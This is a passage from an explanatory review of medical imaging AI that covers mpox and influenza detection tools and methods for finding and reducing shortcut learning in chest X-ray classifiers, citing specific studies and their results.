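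More recently, Soe, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Differentiate Mpox From Common Skin Lesions*, made a more relevant comparison, between mpox and the skin conditions common at a sexual health clinic in Melbourne. Jiang, McNeil and colleagues (2025), in *Mpox lesion counting with semantic and instance segmentation methods*, trained networks to count sores, which helps to track the illness after a doctor has diagnosed it. Combining several of their networks did not beat the best single one, probably because the networks made the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the supply of good photographs, rather than the method, limits performance.

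### What the doctor would do next

A result is useful if it changes the patient's care. For suspected influenza, a doctor can prescribe an antiviral, take a swab, or ask the patient to return the next day for another test. Nodoca might help with the last group. In the approval trial, 42 patients had influenza according to PCR but a negative antigen test, and the published counts imply that nodoca flagged 28 of them. It also flagged 55 patients without influenza. A doctor who used it after a negative antigen test would therefore find two-thirds of the missed infections, but only about one in three flagged patients would have influenza. That probability might justify early treatment for a frail patient during an epidemic.

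Some clinics use it in the opposite order. *Bio-sampling alternative diagnostic imaging for telemedicine* (2026) describes a routine in which the camera comes first and only the patients it flags go on to an antigen test. In the trial, this would have reduced the number of swabs from 659 to 204. But it would have detected only the infections that were positive on both tests, which were 121 of 196 (62%), while swabbing everyone would have found 79%. AMED reports that nodoca shortened the testing process by 504 seconds, or about 70%. None of these studies measured whether patients received treatment sooner or recovered faster.

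A doctor who suspects mpox will swab a sore and ask the patient to isolate, whatever result a network gives for a photograph. A negative result does not justify skipping the swab when the network misses 9% of mpox pictures and 21% of those showing the head. The network could change the decision when the doctor had not suspected mpox, for example in a patient with no known contact. Thieme and colleagues note that the official case definitions missed many such patients.

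Detecting mpox from photographs could also prompt people to seek care. Thieme's team released PoxApp, a web app that combines a photograph with seven questions and recommends testing, vaccination or quarantine. It runs a smaller network than the one in their main test, so the published accuracy does not apply to it directly. If it were equally accurate and 1,000 worried people used it, 10 of whom had mpox, it would flag about 9 of the 10 and about 100 of the others. Testing about 110 people to find 9 cases might be worthwhile during an outbreak, if the 100 without mpox do not quarantine for weeks while they wait for results.

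The photograph would matter most where no laboratory can test a swab, because the network's result might then decide the diagnosis. In a rural Congolese clinic, a doctor may mainly need to know whether a child has mpox or chickenpox. If the network performed there as it did on the test pictures, about one in three children with chickenpox would go into isolation for mpox, possibly alongside children who have it.

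## Tests for shortcuts, and what each one misses

External testing can show that a network does worse on new images, but not why, and it misses some shortcuts. Since the COVID-19 networks failed, researchers have developed more direct tests. Some check the images before training, and others check the trained network. Most of the experiments use chest X-rays, and several concern a collapsed lung or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) instead of an infection. The same shortcuts, such as image contrast or the patient's sex, could also affect networks for pneumonia and COVID-19.

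### Detectors for one suspected shortcut

Dhont and colleagues concluded that networks trained on COVIDx recognised an image's source from overall pixel values, such as contrast. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by training networks that each detect one suspected shortcut.

The researchers randomly divided 46,894 chest X-rays whose reports mentioned no disease into two equal groups. They changed the contrast of every image in one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because all the lungs were normal, the network could succeed only by recognising the change in contrast. They built a detector for sharpness in the same way.

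Each detector then had to pass two tests on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, which had collected images of patients with and without COVID-19 at the same hospitals over the same months. The detector should not separate the two groups using the unaltered images, because otherwise it might be responding to the disease. It should separate them perfectly after the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group's images. The detectors had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56 on the unaltered images and separated the altered ones without error.

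The team then used the detectors to look for differences between patients with and without COVID-19 in four other collections:

| Collection | AUC of sharpness detector | AUC of contrast detector |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Valencia region, Spain | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, a public collection from several institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

In COVIDx, the detectors could usually identify the patients with COVID-19, although they had been trained without any images of the disease. A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A network trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three collections.

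Each detector finds only the shortcut it was trained to find, so the three collections that passed could still contain others, such as a difference in the patients' sex or position. A detector can also show that a shortcut is available in the images, but not whether a particular network uses it.

Researchers must also decide how far an AUC can be from 0.5 before it indicates a shortcut. According to Zhang and colleagues, any significant difference does. Yet they treated the Spanish collection as free of the contrast shortcut, although its 95% confidence interval for contrast, 0.55 to 0.57, excludes 0.5. The difference is small, but a network could combine several weak clues of this kind.

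### Saliency maps as a warning of errors

Developers use saliency maps to audit networks and also propose showing one beside each result, assuming that a doctor will notice when the network has used the wrong part of the image. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether the maps can give such a warning.

A transformer and a CNN with CheXNet's 121-layer design were trained on the NIH's chest X-rays, then tested on new patients from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network judged whether up to 12 findings, including pneumonia, were present, making 303,768 decisions in total. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so a reliable warning would have been valuable.

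For each flag, the researchers divided the share of the map's highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If 90% of the highlighting falls on a chest that fills 60% of the image, the ratio is 1.5. A map that highlights the whole image evenly has a ratio of 1. If errors came from markers and borders, wrong flags would have lower ratios than correct ones.

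The table shows how well this measure separated the CNN's correct flags from its wrong ones, compared with the network's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the cut-off:

| Hospital | AUC of the map measure | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Adding the map measure to a confidence-based warning system calibrated at the NIH did not help. The upper confidence limit for the change in AUC was no more than 0.011 for either network at any hospital, and the CNN's AUC in Hanoi fell by 0.023. At the NIH, flags with maps concentrated on the chest had been slightly more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right, so the combined system applied the wrong correction there. The researchers attribute much of this reversal to differences in which findings the CNN flagged at each hospital. The NIH's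 automatically extracted labels may also have counted some correct flags as errors.

How the software calculates these maps partly explains the result. For this design of CNN, the map divides the network's score by location, so its values add up to the score, apart from a constant. A confident false alarm therefore has strong highlighting somewhere, usually on the chest. A hazy patch can produce much the same map whether or not it is pneumonia. A shortcut such as contrast is even harder to spot on a map because it has no particular location.

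The maps also located findings less accurately than radiologists did. For 57.5% of findings in the Stanford images, the brightest point of the CNN's map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, 88.8% of their points fell inside the outline.

Chapagai and colleagues measured only how concentrated the maps were, not how radiologists use them, so maps may help in other ways. The CNN's confidence was a better guide to errors than the maps, though a modest one. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the CNN's flags reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50.3%.

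### Comparing maps across a whole collection

A pattern that is invisible in one map may show up across a thousand. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that compares the maps of three networks. The first is the diagnostic network under test. If the suspected shortcut is the patient's sex, the second is trained to make the same diagnosis from a balanced collection of images, in which sex does not predict the disease, and the third is trained only to recognise sex.

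OSCAR divides each map into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank across the test images. It then calculates how closely the diagnostic network's ranking matches the sex network's, after removing the similarity that the balanced network can explain. A value near 1 suggests that the diagnostic network relies on sex, and a value near 0 suggests that it does not.

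The researchers tried this on pleural effusion with 10,000 training X-rays. In all but 50 of them, patients with the condition were women and patients without it were men. The correlation was about 0.9 for one CNN design and 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as they added more exceptions to the pattern.

A simpler check, testing whether the patient's sex can be predicted from a network's internal features, would have been misleading because a network can contain that information without using it for the diagnosis. The researchers could predict sex from the first CNN's features with an AUC of 0.92. The AUC was almost the same, 0.91, for the version trained on balanced data, although that network was much more accurate for the groups the shortcut harmed.

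OSCAR was less useful for correcting the problem. When the researchers used its results to reduce the influence of the regions linked to sex, the first CNN's accuracy in the group with the worst results rose from 25.9% to 30.3%, but the other CNN's fell from 34.6% to 33.4%. Signs of sex are probably spread across much of a chest X-ray, so there is no single region to suppress.

The method also requires someone to suspect the shortcut, label it in every image and align the images so that the regions correspond. The comparison network needs balanced data, which early COVID-19 collections could not have provided for the most important shortcut, the source of the image.

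### Adding a finding to a normal X-ray

Changing one thing in an image and measuring the effect on the score gives more direct evidence than a map, as DeGrave's team showed by swapping markers by hand. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that changes the disease shown in a real X-ray. It follows a short written instruction, such as "middle lobe pneumonia", and tries to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged.

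Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, and they saw pneumonia in 89% of the images to which the program was supposed to add it. The team then added one of six findings to each of a set of normal X-rays and measured how the scores of four existing networks changed. They converted each score to a percentile so they could compare the networks, which used different scales.

Adding one finding changed every network's scores for the others. In ElixrB, a Google model, the scores for pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the program added a different finding. The researchers concluded that the networks use the presence of any disease as a shortcut for detecting each particular disease. This could happen because sicker patients often have several findings, so a network can lower its training loss by learning to recognise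 general illness. It would be a serious fault in detecting infections, since a patient with a tumour might receive a high pneumonia score.

The program may have caused some of the rise. It also produced an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images where the instruction named an unrelated finding, and in 92% of those where it named edema, so a higher score for an enlarged heart was often correct. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so it is unknown how many real X-rays they would have called unrealistic.

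RoentMod might also change things that a human reader can't see. It uses an image generator called RoentGen, and Zhang's contrast detector could distinguish RoentGen's artificial X-rays from real ones almost perfectly. RoentMod starts from a real X-ray, so its images may differ less from real ones. Passing normal X-rays through RoentMod without adding a finding would show how much the editing alone affects the scores.

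Cooke and colleagues only added findings to images. Removing findings would test more directly whether the COVID-19 networks relied on shortcuts. If a program erased the pneumonia from a patient's X-ray and the network's score stayed high, the network must have been using something else in the image.

### Cleaning a collection before training

Another approach is to remove likely shortcuts before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a free set of tools developed and tested on X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC standardises pixel values, crops borders, fills in text and markers with artificial background, and flags unsuitable images for review. It also produces a report on the collection, so developers can see, for example, whether one manufacturer's machines supplied most of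 the positive cases.

Text removal cleared all the text from 88.5% of the images, and another 8.9% had no text to remove. In about 0.5%, it mistakenly altered part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. The tool for flagging poor-quality images had a specificity of 96.7% but a sensitivity of only 34.0%, mainly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels. It flagged all the other poor-quality images, such as blurred ones.

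Checking the images themselves is useful because their metadata is often missing or wrong. The description field named the view, such as frontal or side, in only 56.5% of the files, and 2.9% of those descriptions would have led a developer to treat a side view as a frontal one.

Networks trained to recognise frontal views from the original images became less accurate when the text was missing, which suggests that they had partly relied on it. Networks trained on cleaned images did well with or without the text.

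This does not show that cleaning improves diagnosis, and removing the markers did not solve the problem for DeGrave's or Dhont's networks. AutoQC goes further by also reducing the differences in pixel values between manufacturers. Running Zhang's detectors on COVIDx before and after AutoQC would show whether this is enough to hide where an image came from.

### Training a network to ignore a shortcut

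If a shortcut can't be removed from the images, developers can try to stop the network from using it. The simplest method is rebalancing. Suppose 4,750 of the 5,000 patients with a disease come from hospital A, and 4,750 of the 5,000 without it come from hospital B. Showing the network images of the 250 ill patients from B and the 250 healthy ones from A 19 times as often as the others during training makes the hospital useless for predicting the disease.

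Feature separation is a more elaborate method. The network's final features are divided into two sets, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the shortcut. The training loss then includes a penalty that grows when the two sets carry the same information:

loss = errors in predicting the disease and the shortcut + weight × dependence between the two sets of features

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several methods for reducing shortcut learning. For chest X-rays, they chose training images of which 95% showed either a man with pleural effusion or a woman without it. They then tested the networks on images with the pattern reversed. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing alone raised it to 0.84, and the best feature-separation methods reached 0.85, a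 difference well within the variation between training runs.

Separation did remove more information about sex. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could identify sex from the disease features with 67% accuracy, compared with 52–54% after the best separation methods and 50% by guessing. The difference could matter if the relationship between sex and disease changed in some other way. But all the images came from one hospital's collection, so the study can't show how much accuracy either method would recover at another hospital. The researchers also tackled one known shortcut at a time, and they note that a network may switch to a different one.

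### When the source and the disease coincide completely

Müller and Berens tested patterns that held for up to 98% of the training images, but not 100%. If every ill patient comes from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B, rebalancing is impossible because there are no exceptions to repeat. The disease and hospital labels are then identical, so penalising the network for recognising the hospital would also penalise it for recognising the disease.

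Ordinary training also favours the shortcut in this situation. A network that scores every image from A at 0.99 and every image from B at 0.01 has an average loss of about 0.01. A network that based its scores on the lungs would have a higher loss, because some infected people have normal-looking X-rays. The training data would not show that this second network was better.

Only information from other images can break the tie. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) used a "teacher" network trained on a small set of images without the shortcut. A "student" network then learned from the larger, contaminated collection, with a loss that penalized both errors against the labels and differences from the teacher's predictions. The two networks' predictions were compared at the final output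 and at several layers inside the network.

The researchers tested this on collapsed lungs. They had 2,914 training X-rays from Stanford and used a fifth of them, about 580, for the teacher. In the rest, they added an artificial shortcut to every image with the disease. They then measured the AUC on clean X-rays from a Boston hospital:

| Shortcut added | Ordinary training | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|
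| Faint noise over the whole image | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Small square, always in the same place | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Small square in varying places | 0.69 | 0.76 |

A network trained on the same images without the shortcut reached 0.74, so the teacher recovered all or nearly all of the lost accuracy. A common alternative, pasting patches from one training image into another, worked fairly well against the squares (0.69 and 0.72) but not against the noise (0.53). This is a concern for COVID-19 networks because differences between X-ray machines are more like noise than like a square.

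The location of the penalty mattered. The student did much worse on test images that contained the shortcuts when it had to match only the teacher's final predictions. The researchers also attached a classifier to each layer and found that noise made the network overconfident from the earliest layers, while the squares had little effect until later ones.

The method's weakness is that the teacher needs a clean training set, free of shortcuts. Boland and colleagues knew theirs was clean because they had added the shortcuts themselves, but a hospital would have to find and exclude shortcuts it may not know about. The student was noticeably worse even when only 5% of the diseased images in the teacher's training set contained the noise or the fixed square. A team with 580 clean images could also train on those alone, so the contaminated images are worth using only if the student outperforms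 its teacher.

For COVID-19, a clean set would need images of patients with and without the disease from the same hospitals in the same weeks, which the early public collections lacked. Developers who had such images, as with the Henry Ford network and DeGrave's matched collection, got stable results without a special training method.

### Newer types of network

The transformers in these studies had much the same problems as CNNs. Zhang and colleagues used four CNNs and one transformer for their detectors, and the transformer learned to recognise contrast and sharpness as easily as the CNNs. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the average AUC on the findings shared with Stanford fell from 0.86 to 0.82 for the CNN and from 0.84 to 0.80 for the transformer. With a cut-off chosen at the NIH, the CNN detected 0.8% of the Stanford patients with pulmonary edema and the transformer detected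 none, although both still ranked these patients fairly well.

Vision-language models learn from X-rays together with the text of medical reports. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) examined one called MedCLIP by attaching simple classifiers to 17 points in the part that processes images, which is a CNN. For collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.84 in patients with a chest drain, a known shortcut, and 0.81 in those without. The model also overestimated the probability of disease.

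The difference of 0.03 is much smaller than in an older CNN that Pedersen and colleagues cite, which had an AUC of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because a program labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung, and it missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers checked by eye. They interpret the way confidence rises through the layers as a sign of shortcuts, which is weaker evidence than editing an image and measuring how the score changes.

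Training on more varied data does seem to help. Cooke and colleagues measured how well several networks detected pneumonia on PadChest, a Spanish collection that none of the networks below had trained on:

| Network | Image-processing part | Training images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | CNN | NIH | 0.67 |
| Network trained with RoentMod | CNN | NIH and artificial images | 0.69 |
| ElixrB | CNN | Boston and about 650,000 private X-rays from India and Illinois | 0.79 |
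| Ark+ | Transformer | Six public collections | 0.88 |

Ark+ was the most accurate and the least affected by added findings, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for everything else by 20 to 58 percentile points. It is a transformer and had more varied training data than the networks trained only on NIH images, so it's unclear from the table whether the architecture or the data made the difference. ElixrB, which uses a CNN to process images, also outperformed those networks by a wide margin. Adding RoentMod's edited images to the training data raised the AUC by only 0.02.

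None of these studies tested general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions about any image, on chest infections. Many of the tests would be hard to apply to such models, because outsiders cannot run a detector on training images that a company keeps private, and saliency maps and layer-by-layer classifiers require access to the model's internals. Tests that edit the image require only the model's answers. A hospital could swap the laterality markers on two X-rays, as DeGrave's team did, and check whether either diagnosis changes.
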